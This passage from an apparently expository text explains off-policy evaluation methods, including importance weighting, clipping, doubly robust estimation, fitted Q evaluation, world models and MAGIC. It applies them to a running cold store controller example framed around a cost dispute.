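Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, observe that large industrial systems often use deterministic policies because trying many actions at random is inefficient and risky. A deterministic controller has no overlap with the alternative policy wherever the two would have acted differently. Its operator also cannot easily prepare for later disputes because, as Douglas and colleagues note, the policy someone will want to evaluate may not be known in advance.

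Suppose the cold store's controller had never pre-cooled. Its mean cost would be $81. The old rule would have acted as the controller did on the 700 mild days, which contribute $42 to the rule's mean cost. It would have pre-cooled on the 300 hot days, but the log would contain no pre-cooled days.

Standard software may still produce an answer. Plain importance weighting gives the old rule a mean cost of $42, as if hot days cost nothing. Tanaka and colleagues show that the method in effect assigns an outcome of zero to every action the controller never took. That makes an alternative look worse when the outcome is a reward and better when it is a cost. The problem shows up in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is only 0.7. It does not show up in the effective sample size, which rises to 700 because the 700 mild days all have a weight of 1.

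The log supports only a range of answers. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits a policy's value into a part that the log determines and a part that it doesn't, then bounds the second part. If a hot day can cost anywhere from $0 to $250, hot days contribute between $0 and $75 to the old rule's mean cost, which then lies between $42 and $117. The controller could therefore have done anywhere from $36 better to $39 worse than the old rule, even before allowing for chance variation in the logged costs.

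These limits are too loose to show which policy was better. The controller's own hot-day cost of $130 lies between $0 and $250, so the range always includes the possibility that the two policies cost the same. But the calculation does show that the old rule was cheaper if pre-cooled hot days would have cost less than $130 on average. An engineer might be able to establish that from the compressors' power ratings and the electricity tariff.

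Narrower limits are possible when the controller pre-cooled on some hot days. Suppose it pre-cooled only when the forecast was 32°C or lower, and pre-cooled days at 32°C cost $105 on average. If the mean cost changes by at most $5 per degree, pre-cooled days at 34°C would cost between $95 and $115 on average. Khan and colleagues develop this method and find, on two partly simulated datasets, that it gives valid limits that are tighter than those possible without an assumption about how quickly the mean changes. The $5 figure is still an assumption, because the log has no pre-cooled days above 32°C. An expert should therefore report how large it could be before the finding changed.

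A controller with a threshold also provides some direct evidence. If it pre-cools whenever the forecast is at least 30°C, days with forecasts just below and just above 30°C are nearly alike except for the pre-cooling. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm as Experiment*, extend this idea to complicated algorithms by rerunning the algorithm on many inputs close to each logged one. The share of runs that choose an action approximates the probability of that action. The analyst can estimate the action's effect from the log only where this probability is strictly between 0 and 1, and so can learn whether pre-cooling helped at around 30°C but not at 38°C.

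Tanaka and colleagues found a different source of variation in users' clicks on ranked lists, such as search results. Clicks vary even if the system always shows a user the same list, so weights based on click probabilities can replace the usual ones. The method assumes that what happens after a click depends only on the item and the user, not on the rest of the list, and a cold store has no obvious equivalent of a click.

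The remaining option is to change the alternative. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluation without overlap, describes methods that replace the alternative policy with one that the log can support, for example one that makes the controller somewhat more likely to pre-cool wherever it already sometimes did so. This can help an owner decide how to adjust the controller. It does not test the operator's claim about the old rule, and a court that has already settled on an alternative may have no use for the result.

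## Reweighting the log by importance sampling

Importance sampling uses the weights from the overlap check to estimate the alternative policy's value. The analyst needs the action probabilities but no model of how pre-cooling affects costs.

### Why the weights work

Write b(a | x) for the controller's probability of taking action a in situation x, as π(a | x) is the alternative's. Multiplying and dividing each term of the alternative's value by b(a | x) leaves the value unchanged:

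V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) μ(x, a) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ b(a | x) · [π(a | x) / b(a | x)] · μ(x, a)

The right-hand side is an average over situations and actions as the controller produced them, which is what the log contains. The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight w. An analyst with n records can therefore estimate the alternative's value by averaging weight times outcome:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

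Here yᵢ is the outcome of record i. The estimate still depends on overlap, consistency and the absence of hidden confounders.

In the cold store, the 60 pre-cooled hot days have a weight of 5 and contribute 60 × 5 × $100 = $30,000. The 630 mild days without pre-cooling have a weight of 1.11 and contribute $42,000. The other 310 days have a weight of zero. The total is $72,000, so the old rule would have cost $72.00 per site-day. The controller cost $79.90, which makes it look $7.90 a day worse.

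### How precise the estimate is

Suppose costs have a standard deviation of $40 within each of the four groups of days. Each record contributes (1 − w)y to the estimated difference between the controller and the old rule. These contributions have a standard deviation of about $126.50, so the standard error over 1,000 independent records is about $4.00. The 95 percent confidence interval, about $0.06 to $15.74, barely excludes zero.

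That result depends on the site-days being independent. If the log covers ten warehouses in the same region, they share weather and electricity prices. A correlation of 0.1 between the contributions of warehouses on the same day would raise the standard error to about $5.50 and widen the interval to about −$2.90 to $18.70.

In the other direction, some of the $4.00 is avoidable, because it comes from chance variation in how often the controller pre-cooled. With 70 pre-cooled hot days instead of 60, the estimate would be $77, although nothing about the costs had changed. Self-normalised importance sampling corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

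V̂(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

With 70 pre-cooled hot days, the weights add up to 1,050 and the estimate is $73.33. In the actual log they add up to exactly 1,000, so the estimate stays at $72.00, but its standard error falls from $4.03 to about $2.22. Hanna and colleagues found that estimating the action probabilities from the log can also reduce error, so the $4.00 overstates the error for an analyst who got the 0.20 by counting.

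Self-normalising introduces some bias, which disappears as the log grows. If only one record has a weight above zero, the estimate is that record's outcome, whatever its weight. But the estimate always stays within the range of the logged outcomes, while a plain weighted average can fall outside it. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, ran thousands of experiments in eight simulated environments and found that self-normalised weights were usually more accurate than plain ones. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) applies the same weights to the whole distribution of outcomes, so an analyst can estimate, for instance, how often a day under the old rule would have cost more than $200.

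### Clipping large weights

Another common remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. In the cold store, a limit of 3 would reduce the standard error of the old rule's estimated cost from $4.03 to about $2.59. It would also reduce the estimate from $72 to $60, because the pre-cooled hot days would represent only 180 of the 300 hot days. Clipping always lowers the estimate, which makes the alternative look better when outcomes are costs and worse when they are rewards. An expert who clips should therefore report both the limit and the unclipped estimate.

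*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) gives rigorous confidence intervals around the clipped average. These intervals cover sampling error but not the weight that clipping removed. An analyst can bound the missing cost separately if a day's cost has known limits. Here clipping removes 0.12 of the average weight, so if a hot day costs between $0 and $250, the missing cost is between $0 and $30. The old rule's cost is then between $60 and $90, before allowing for sampling error. The controller's $79.90 is inside that range, so an analyst who clips at 3 can no longer tell which policy was cheaper.

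### Estimating the difference directly

The operator wants to know whether the old rule would have been cheaper, and an analyst can often estimate the difference between two policies more precisely than the value of either. Both estimates use the same records, so a run of unusually expensive days raises both and partly cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. In the standard formula for the variance (the square of the standard error), this appears as a covariance term:

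Var(V̂₁ − V̂₂) = Var(V̂₁) + Var(V̂₂) − 2 Cov(V̂₁, V̂₂)

The variance of the difference between the old rule's estimate and the controller's is 16.26 + 2.48 − 2.73 = 16.01, so the standard error is $4.00. An expert who treated the two estimates as independent would leave out the covariance term and get $4.33, so the interval would run from −$0.59 to $16.39 and include zero.

*Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) develops estimators of the difference in value between any two policies that overlap with the one that produced the log. When one of the two is the deployed policy, as here, the basic estimator is the average of (1 − w)y. The paper shows that the estimated difference has a smaller variance than the alternative's estimated value whenever the deployed policy's variance is less than twice the covariance. The cold store barely meets this condition, with a deployed-policy variance of 2.48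 and twice the covariance equal to 2.73.

The gain is much larger for similar policies. Suppose the operator asks about changing the controller to pre-cool on 30 percent of hot days instead of 20 percent. The changed controller's estimated cost has a standard error of $1.57, but its estimated saving of $0.90 has a standard error of only $0.49. Jeunen (2026) explains in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* that where two policies would take the same action, the outcome adds noise but no information about the difference. If two policies are identical, every record gets a weight of zero in the difference, so the variance is exactly zero, as Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026) note in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*. They also warn that the variance comes mostly from the cases where the policies differ, which for the old rule are the hot days.

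Jeunen and Ustimenko's best estimator also subtracts a fixed baseline β from every outcome:

(1/n) Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ)(yᵢ − β)

The weights average 1 over many logs, so the baseline doesn't change the expected answer, but it shrinks the amounts that the large weights multiply. The best baseline is the average outcome with each record weighted by (1 − w)², which is about $103.75 in the cold store. All four calculations give a difference of $7.90, but their intervals are very different.

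| How the analyst calculates the difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtracting plain estimates, ignoring covariance | $4.33 | −$0.59 to $16.39 |
| Plain weights, with covariance | $4.00 | $0.06 to $15.74 |
| Self-normalised weights | $1.88 | $4.21 to $11.59 |
| Plain weights with the best baseline | $1.50 | $4.96 to $10.84 |

The narrower intervals are legitimate, but an expert who tries all four estimators and reports the most convenient result has the same problem as one who searches for a comparator. The parties should agree on the estimator before anyone sees the outcomes. Of the four, I expect a baseline or self-normalised weights to be the easiest to defend.

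Estimating two algorithms' performance from the same data can make the comparison more accurate, even when each estimate is noisier. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, simulated 10,000 comparisons of two fairly similar algorithms. Comparing average results from two separate groups of users, as in an ordinary experiment, picked the worse algorithm in 27.49 percent of trials. Reweighting one algorithm's log did so in 9.05 percent, even though its estimates of each algorithm's performance varied more.

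### Linked decisions and the curse of horizon

So far each site-day has counted as a separate decision. If cold left over from one day affects the next day's cost, the analyst has to ask how likely the alternative was to produce the whole sequence of actions. The weight up to day t is the product of the daily weights:

Wₜ = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₜ

With n sequences of T days each, there are three common estimators of the total cost of a sequence:

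- **Trajectory-wise:** (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ,T (yᵢ,₁ + … + yᵢ,T)
- **Per-decision:** (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ Wᵢ,ₜ yᵢ,ₜ
- **Self-normalised per-decision:** Σₜ (Σᵢ Wᵢ,ₜ yᵢ,ₜ / Σᵢ Wᵢ,ₜ)

The trajectory-wise estimator weights every day's cost by the full product. The per-decision version uses only the product up to that day, because what the controller did on the 20th cannot affect the cost on the 10th. Leaving out the later factors removes noise without adding bias.

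Products of weights soon become unmanageable. Take a month with 9 hot days and 21 mild ones. The controller acts as the old rule would have on all 30 days with probability

0.2⁹ × 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.000000056

or about once in 18 million months. A matching month would have a weight of about 18 million and every other month a weight of zero. The log of 1,000 site-days contains only 33 such months, so the trajectory-wise estimate of the old rule's cost would almost certainly be $0. The self-normalised estimate would be zero divided by zero.

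Per-decision weights help only with the start of each month. If the first ten days include three hot ones, the controller matches the old rule on all ten about once in 261 months. An analyst could do better with engineering evidence that stored cold is gone after two days. Each day's cost would then need only the weights for that day and the day before, and their product would be at most 25.

The variance of these estimators can grow exponentially with the number of linked decisions, and self-normalising does not generally prevent this. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gave the problem its name. Uehara and colleagues show that no estimator can always avoid exponential growth unless the analyst assumes something more about how the system behaves.

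### Weighting states instead of sequences

Liu and colleagues assume that the system is Markov, meaning that its present state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. It then doesn't matter which sequence of actions led to a state, only how often each policy would reach it. Each record gets the product of two weights:

[d_π(s) / d_b(s)] × [π(a | s) / b(a | s)]

Here d_π(s) and d_b(s) are the long-run shares of time that the alternative and the controller spend in state s. The second factor is the ordinary weight for a single action, so the product no longer grows with the horizon.

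One example is a ring of states in which one policy usually moves clockwise and the other usually moves counterclockwise. Over a long sequence the two policies take very different actions, so the product of action weights varies enormously. But both policies visit every state equally often, so the state weight is always 1 and the analyst needs only the action weight for a single step.

Suppose that each day in a cold store affects the next only through whether the room starts cold, which it does after a day of pre-cooling, and that the weather varies independently from day to day. Under the controller, 13 percent of days start cold, and under the old rule 30 percent would, so days that start cold get a state weight of 0.30/0.13, or about 2.3. A hot, pre-cooled day that started cold gets a total weight of about 11.5, compared with 18 million for a matching month.

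The alternative never ran, so nobody can observe how often it would visit each state. Liu and colleagues instead use a balance condition, which requires the weight of a state to equal the average weight of the logged steps that lead into it. In the cold store, 130 pre-cooled days led to a cold start. Sixty were hot, with an action weight of 5, and 70 were mild, with an action weight of 0, so the average is again about 2.3. With detailed sensor readings, the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so the analyst cannot take such averages directly. The method then searches for the state weights that come closest to satisfying the balance condition across a broad set of test functions.

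Several assumptions replace the long products:

- The logged state has to contain everything that carries over. If nobody recorded the temperature of the stored goods, two days that look identical in the log may have started with different amounts of stored cold.
- The controller must have visited every state that the alternative would visit. If the old rule would have kept the rooms colder for weeks than the controller ever did, the log has no records to reweight.
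- The original method also requires a known deployed policy and data from the system's long-run behaviour. Mousavi, Li and Liu (2020), in *Black-box Off-policy Estimation For Infinite-horizon Reinforcement Learning*, remove both requirements.

Uehara and colleagues show that under the Markov assumption, the error can grow polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially. If the system's behaviour also stays the same over time, an analyst can learn from one long sequence, which may be all that a single plant can supply. If it changes with the season, the analyst needs separate state weights for different times and many sequences to estimate them.

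Reducing variance in this way can introduce bias. Tang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, warns that the bias can be large when the state weights are badly estimated, and proposes adding a model of future outcomes to reduce it. Voloshin and colleagues found the method of Liu and colleagues highly competitive over long horizons when the states were few and simple. It could do worse than other methods when the state was an image, because a suitable measure of similarity between states was hard to choose.

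### Bounds that hold without large-sample approximations

The intervals above rely on the average over many records being approximately normally distributed. This can fail badly when a few rare records have very large weights, because an estimate from a log that happens to contain none of them will look much more precise than it is. Some methods give bounds that hold for any sample size, as long as outcomes have known limits.

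Older bounds of this kind can be too loose to use. For a cold store where a day costs between $0 and $250, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the weighted outcomes, puts the old rule's cost below about $120 with 95 percent confidence. The empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the observed variance of those outcomes, lowers this to about $99. Both bounds are above the controller's $79.90, so neither shows that the old rule would have cost less.

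The problem is far worse with linked decisions. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, used 100,000 sequences of up to 20 decisions from a simulated car climbing a hill, with each sequence scored from 0 to 1. The weighted scores averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the alternative's value, and the empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703. Both bounds are true but useless, because the score cannot be negative.

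Thomas and colleagues' own lower bound was 0.154. To calculate it, they replace every weighted score above a threshold with the threshold, then apply a version of the empirical Bernstein bound to the resulting scores. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the new average is also a valid lower bound on the original. The threshold must not depend on the data used for the bound, so they choose it with a twentieth of the sequences and calculate the bound from the rest.

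Clipping is therefore safe when its bias works against the claim. An expert who wants to show that the old rule was cheaper should first turn costs into savings, for example by subtracting each cost from $250, so that clipping understates the old rule's savings. Clipping the costs directly would exaggerate its advantage.

Such guarantees need a lot of data. In a simulation of online advertising that Thomas and colleagues built from a large company's records, the new policy earned about 0.086 clicks per sequence and the old one about 0.0765. They needed 2 million sequences to establish with 95 percent confidence that the new policy was better. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that such requirements rule out the method where data are scarce, as in robotics. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the log. It needs less data,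 but its bounds are approximate.

Later work has tightened the exact bounds and relaxed their conditions. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives an exact bound for self-normalised weights. The bound requires independent records, known action probabilities and outcomes that are either right or wrong, so it would not apply directly to electricity costs. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) extends the empirical Bernstein approach to weights with no upper limit and to controllers that learned while the log was being recorded.

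*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also allows for both, and its intervals were narrower in simulations than those of Thomas and colleagues. In its method, a hypothetical gambler bets on each record in turn that the alternative's value is higher than a proposed figure. If the figure is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. The analyst therefore rejects every figure against which the gambler's wealth reaches 20 times the stake. The lowest remaining figure is the lower limit, and betting in the opposite direction gives the upper limit. The method also works directly on the difference between two policies.

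Because the 5 percent covers the whole sequence of bets, the interval remains valid however often someone checks it. If the operator instead used an ordinary 95 percent interval, checked the log every month and complained as soon as the controller appeared to be worse, the interval would wrongly exclude zero more than 5 percent of the time. However, Waudby-Smith and colleagues assume that earlier actions do not affect later situations or outcomes, so their guarantee would not cover a comparison of whole policies in a cold store where one day's pre-cooling changes the next day's bill.

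## Modelling the alternative and combining the model with weights

Importance weighting gives 310 of the cold store's 1,000 site-days a weight of zero. An analyst can instead use the log to model how situations and actions affect costs, then use the model to predict how the alternative would have done. This doesn't require the controller's action probabilities, and the estimates usually vary less from one log to another. But a wrong model gives a biased answer, and Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the size of the bias is generally hard to work out from the data.

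### Predicting the cost of each action

Outcome regression is the simplest model-based method and suits decisions that stand alone. The analyst fits a function q̂(x, a) that predicts the cost of action a in situation x. For every logged situation, the analyst then predicts the cost of whatever the alternative would have done, and averages the predictions:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a)

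In the cold store, the group averages can serve as the model. They predict $100 for each of the 300 hot days, when the old rule would have pre-cooled, and $60 for each of the 700 mild days. The average is $72.00, the same as with weights.

The method still requires consistency and no hidden confounders, and the regression must include the right inputs in the right form. A regression that left out the weather would predict $83.85 for any pre-cooled day and $79.31 for any other. The old rule would then appear to cost $80.67, more than the controller's $79.90, which would reverse the finding.

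### Running the alternative in a learned simulator

When decisions are linked, the analyst also has to predict which situations the alternative would have produced. One way is to learn a simulator of the system from the log. Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, set out the steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the next state and the outcome from the current state and action.
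2. Start in a recorded initial state and let the alternative policy choose an action.
3. Draw the outcome and the next state from the model, let the alternative choose again, and continue to the end of the horizon.
4. Add up the outcomes, repeat the run many times and take the average.

This approach usually assumes that the logged state contains everything that carries over from one step to the next. Many simulators also predict each measurement separately, as if the measurements were unrelated once the current state and action are known. In a cold store, such a simulator could predict that a room gets much colder without the compressors drawing any extra power. Zhang and colleagues predicted the measurements one after another, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. This improved predictions of held-out data (records not used for fitting) on every task they tried.

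Errors compound because each prediction is an input to the next. A simulator that predicts the room temperature 0.01°C too low every five minutes would be almost 3°C too low after a day if nothing corrected the error. The alternative policy would then respond to temperatures that the real room would never have reached.

The errors can also grow when a simulated run leaves the range of situations in the log, because the model has no data there. If each five-minute step had a 1 percent chance of taking the run out of that range for good, only about 6 percent of runs would still be inside it after a day.

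### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) predicts total future cost directly, without simulating every sensor reading along the way. Let q̂ₖ(s, a) be the predicted cost over k days if the first action is a and the alternative policy makes all the later decisions. The analyst starts with q̂₀ = 0 and repeatedly fits a new function to the log. In the form that Voloshin and colleagues give, q̂ₖ is the function q that minimises

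Σ [q(sₜ, aₜ) − (yₜ + γ Σₐ π(a | sₜ₊₁) q̂ₖ₋₁(sₜ₊₁, a))]²

The outer sum covers every logged step. The discount γ reduces the importance of later costs, and is 1 if all days count equally.

The first round predicts one day's cost, which in the cold store is $100 for a hot day with pre-cooling and $130 without. Suppose that under the old rule the next day would cost $64 on average after a cold start and $72 after a warm one. The second round predicts two-day costs of $164 and $202. The advantage of pre-cooling grows from $30 to $38 because the prediction now includes the $8 saved the next day. After the last round, the analyst averages the predictions over the starting states, using the actions that the alternative would take first.

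FQE also needs a state that contains everything relevant and a type of function flexible enough to fit the totals in every round. Errors still accumulate, because each round's predictions become part of the next round's training data. Those predictions include totals for actions that the alternative would take next, even if the controller never took them.

Voloshin and colleagues found that predicting the next state was often more prone to small errors than predicting total future outcomes. But an analyst has to refit FQE for each alternative, while a trained simulator can run any number of them.

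### Answers that the log cannot check

All three methods produce an estimate even where the controller never acted as the alternative would have. Uehara and colleagues note that linear regression requires less of the log than importance weighting does. For instance, if costs on pre-cooled days rise in a straight line with temperature, pre-cooled days at two temperatures are enough to fix the line, which gives a cost for every other temperature.

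Suppose the controller never pre-cooled above 32°C. Pre-cooled days cost $87 on average at 28°C, $95 at 30°C and $105 at 32°C. The best-fitting straight line passes within $0.67 of all three averages and predicts a cost of $132 at 38°C. A quadratic curve passes exactly through them and predicts $147. If days at 38°C without pre-cooling cost $140, pre-cooling would appear to save about $8 a day under the line but lose $7 under the curve.

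Because daily costs vary by $40, it would take roughly 30,000 pre-cooled days to tell the line from the curve. Even then, the log would not show whether the better-fitting one still held at 38°C. The usual standard error does not account for this problem, because it assumes that the chosen form is correct. An engineer might know from the compressors' specifications which shape is right, but the finding would then depend on the specifications as well as the log.

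### World models in 2025 and 2026

Developers can also train a simulator, often called a world model if it is large, on data from other systems. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, trained one on more than a million recorded sequences from 80 control environments, then adapted it to three new ones. On a standard set of OPE tasks, it had the lowest average error of the methods they compared. Its predictions cannot go beyond a fixed range taken from the training data, so a cold-store simulator built this way could not predict a higher hourly cost than any in its training data. An expert who used such a model would also have to show that the other systems were similar enough to this one.

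World models often rank policies better than they predict how well each will do. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used a video generator to simulate eight versions of a robot controller and checked the results against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. The simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

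Other simulators, tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), erred in the opposite direction and made tasks look easier than they were, so there is no standard correction. Even the ranking of policies can depend on technical settings. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some simulators ranked two robot policies in the wrong order when they generated video in only two sampling steps, which saves computing time.

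Similar methods now exist for language-model agents, whose long sequences of text actions make importance weights nearly useless. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on one agent's records and used them to rank other agents at tasks such as online shopping. The rankings were mostly right, while plain importance weighting tended to reverse the order. However, most comparisons involved five versions of one agent that differed only in how often they acted at random.

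*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) explains how a poor simulator can still rank policies well. The error in an estimated difference is the error for one policy minus the error for the other, so any error the two share cancels. Suppose a cold-store simulator underestimates the cost of every day by $10. It would put the old rule at $62.00 and the controller at $69.90, and the difference would still be $7.90. But an expert who compared the simulated $62.00 with the controller's actual $79.90 would report a difference of $17.90.

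The expert should therefore run both policies in the simulator. The errors may still not cancel, since a simulator trained on the controller's log is likely to be more accurate for the controller than for the alternative. Ariq and Ahmad found that rankings were less reliable for policies they had tuned further inside the simulator. An opponent should ask whether the expert's alternative was also tuned inside the simulator.

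### Deriving the doubly robust estimator

An analyst who has both a model and action probabilities can use the weights to correct the model. The model's estimate of the alternative's value is wrong by the average of μ(x, a) − q̂(x, a) over the actions that the alternative would take. This average is itself the value of a policy, with the model's prediction error as the outcome, so importance weighting can estimate it. Adding the estimated error to the model's estimate gives the doubly robust estimator:

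V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ [yᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }

If the action probabilities are right, the second term equals the model's error on average and so cancels it, however bad the model is. If the model is right, its prediction errors average zero for every situation and action, even when multiplied by the wrong weights. The estimator is therefore consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the log grows, if either the action probabilities or the model is right.

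When both parts are wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. Writing b̂ for the estimated action probability, the bias is

Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) [b(a | x) / b̂(a | x) − 1] [μ(x, a) − q̂(x, a)]

If the first bracket is 10 percent and the second is $10, the bias is only $1. But double robustness still requires overlap, because where the controller never took the alternative's action, b is zero, the first bracket is −1 and the model's whole error remains.

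The cold store example shows the effect of leaving the weather out of the model, out of the action probabilities, or out of both. If the analyst ignores the weather when estimating the action probabilities, the estimate for pre-cooling is 0.13 every day.

| Weather included in | Model alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | $72.00 | $72.00 | $72.00 |
| Weights only | $80.67 | $72.00 | $72.00 |
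| Model only | $72.00 | $89.60 | $72.00 |
| Neither | $80.67 | $89.60 | $74.14 |

In the last row the doubly robust estimate happens to be fairly close, but nothing guarantees this. An analyst who forgets an input will probably forget it in both the model and the weights, and a hidden confounder is missing from both by definition. So the estimator does not give two independent chances of being right.

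### How much precision it gains

The doubly robust estimate of the difference between the controller and the old rule is again $7.90 per site-day. Its standard error is about $1.50, compared with $4.00 for plain weights, and the 95 percent interval runs from roughly $5.00 to $10.80. As before, the calculation treats the site-days as independent.

As with a fixed baseline, the gain comes from shrinking the amounts the weights multiply. On a pre-cooled hot day, plain weighting multiplies a cost of about $100 by five, while the doubly robust estimator multiplies only the cost's difference from $100, typically about $40.

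Voloshin and colleagues point out that subtracting a constant is the same as doubly robust estimation with a constant as the model. In this log the full model improves on the best baseline by only about two cents. Most of the remaining error comes from the $40 day-to-day variation within each group, which a model of weather and action can't predict.

The efficiency bound is the smallest error that a well-behaved estimator can achieve in a large log without further assumptions about how costs behave. Uehara and colleagues give it as the sum of the unpredictable variation in outcomes, multiplied by the squared weights, and the variation in which situations occurred. For the old rule's cost, these contribute 3.64 and 0.34 to the variance, so the standard error cannot be much below $2.00. An opponent who sees a much smaller figure should ask which additional assumption produced it.

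The doubly robust estimator reaches this bound in large logs if the model and the probabilities are both reasonably accurate. Their errors can shrink more slowly than the final estimate's error as the log grows, so the analyst can use flexible machine-learning methods for both. But a flexible model can fit random variation in its training records, which makes its errors on those records, and therefore the correction, too small. To avoid this, the analyst fits the model on one half of the log and applies the correction to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results.

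### Linked decisions and MAGIC

Jiang and Li extend the estimator to linked decisions by working backwards from the last one. Without discounting, the estimate from day t onwards is

Dₜ = v̂(sₜ) + wₜ [yₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here q̂ is the predicted cost of the remaining days, v̂(s) is the average of q̂(s, a) over the actions the alternative would take, and D is zero after the last day. The average of D₁ over all sequences estimates the alternative's value.

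This removes error from chance in the controller's choice of actions, but not error from chance in the weather or the costs. The daily weights still multiply together. The matching month in the previous section had a weight of about 18 million, so if its last day cost $1 more than the model predicted, the month's estimate would rise by about $18 million.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the problem by self-normalising the weights and then ceasing to use them partway through each sequence. Their method, MAGIC (model and guided importance sampling combining), calculates a series of estimates. One uses the model for the whole sequence, another uses weights for the first decision and the model for the rest, and so on up to weights for every decision.

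MAGIC averages these estimates in the proportions that should minimise the squared bias plus the variance. The variances can be estimated directly from the log. The bias can't, because the true value is unknown, so MAGIC approximates it by the distance between each estimate and a confidence interval around the fully weighted one. In one simulation, the model was unreliable early in each sequence and accurate later, and MAGIC beat both the model and the weighted estimator by using each where it worked best.

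In a small log, the confidence interval is wide and most of the estimates fall inside it. MAGIC then estimates the model's bias as close to zero and gives it a large weight. Thomas and Brunskill chose this because variance is usually the main source of error when data are scarce. For the cold store's 33 months, however, a MAGIC estimate would come mostly from the model, and an expert should report how much weight the model received.

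### Choosing a method

Voloshin and colleagues found no method that was consistently the best. Even the method that most often came within 10 percent of the best result did so in only 30 percent of their test conditions. Their guidelines and the limits described above suggest these starting points.

| Features of the log | First choice | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate decisions, known action probabilities, good overlap | Doubly robust | A few very large weights |
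| Few linked decisions, similar policies | Self-normalised weights, or doubly robust with self-normalised weights | Too few sequences that match the alternative |
| Many linked decisions, complete state description | FQE or state weights | Extrapolation to actions the controller never took |
| Many linked decisions, incomplete state description | MAGIC with FQE as its model | Heavy reliance on the model in a small log |
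| Action probabilities unknown and hard to estimate | FQE | No separate correction for the model's errors |
| No overlap | Limits on the answer, or a model backed by engineering evidence | A precise figure based on extrapolation |

A long horizon reduces accuracy most for methods that multiply weights, but a large mismatch between the policies can reduce it even more. In one pair of experiments by Voloshin and colleagues, lengthening the horizon made estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in mismatch made them about 100 times less accurate. When the log is small and the policies are very different, a simple model often does better than a doubly robust estimate.

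A model alone is also the better choice when the action probabilities are poorly estimated, because the correction may add more error than it removes. If the state description is seriously incomplete, the combined methods do better because they correct the model. An analyst often can't tell from the log how incomplete the description is, so engineers who know the plant should help make this choice.

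Evidence in a dispute should be credible as well as accurate on average, and Jiang and Li argue that every assumption in an evaluation makes it less credible. If each site-day in the cold store is a separate decision and the action probabilities are known, the doubly robust estimator is the natural choice because it barely depends on the model being right. If stored cold lasts into the next day, the analyst can use the two-day version.

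### Checks for an opponent to run

**Held-out prediction.** The opponent should ask how well the model predicts records that the expert did not use to fit it. These should be whole weeks or whole warehouses, because neighbouring days are too similar to test the model properly. Average accuracy is not enough. The regression without weather predicts the right average cost for pre-cooled days and for the rest, but it is $16 too low on pre-cooled hot days and $19 too high on mild days without pre-cooling, and the estimate for the old rule depends on these two groups. The problem shows up when the prediction errors are weighted by the importance weights, because their average is then −$8.67 instead of zero.

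A simulator must pass this test, but passing does not guarantee that it will evaluate policies accurately. Zhang and colleagues trained 96 simulators on each of four tasks and compared their held-out scores with their accuracy at off-policy evaluation (OPE). The simulators with the best scores generally evaluated policies well, but among those with poor scores, a somewhat better score was only a weak sign of better accuracy.

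The opponent should have the expert run the controller's own policy through the model, which should give about $79.90. If the model can't reproduce the results of the policy that ran, its estimate for the alternative deserves little trust. However, this check can miss errors about pre-cooled hot days, because the controller had only 60 of them. If the model overstated the cost of each such day by $20, the controller's result would be off by only $1.20 per site-day, while the old rule's would be off by $6.00. If the controller's software changed partway through the log, the expert can run a better test by fitting the model to the first version's records and predicting the average cost under the second.

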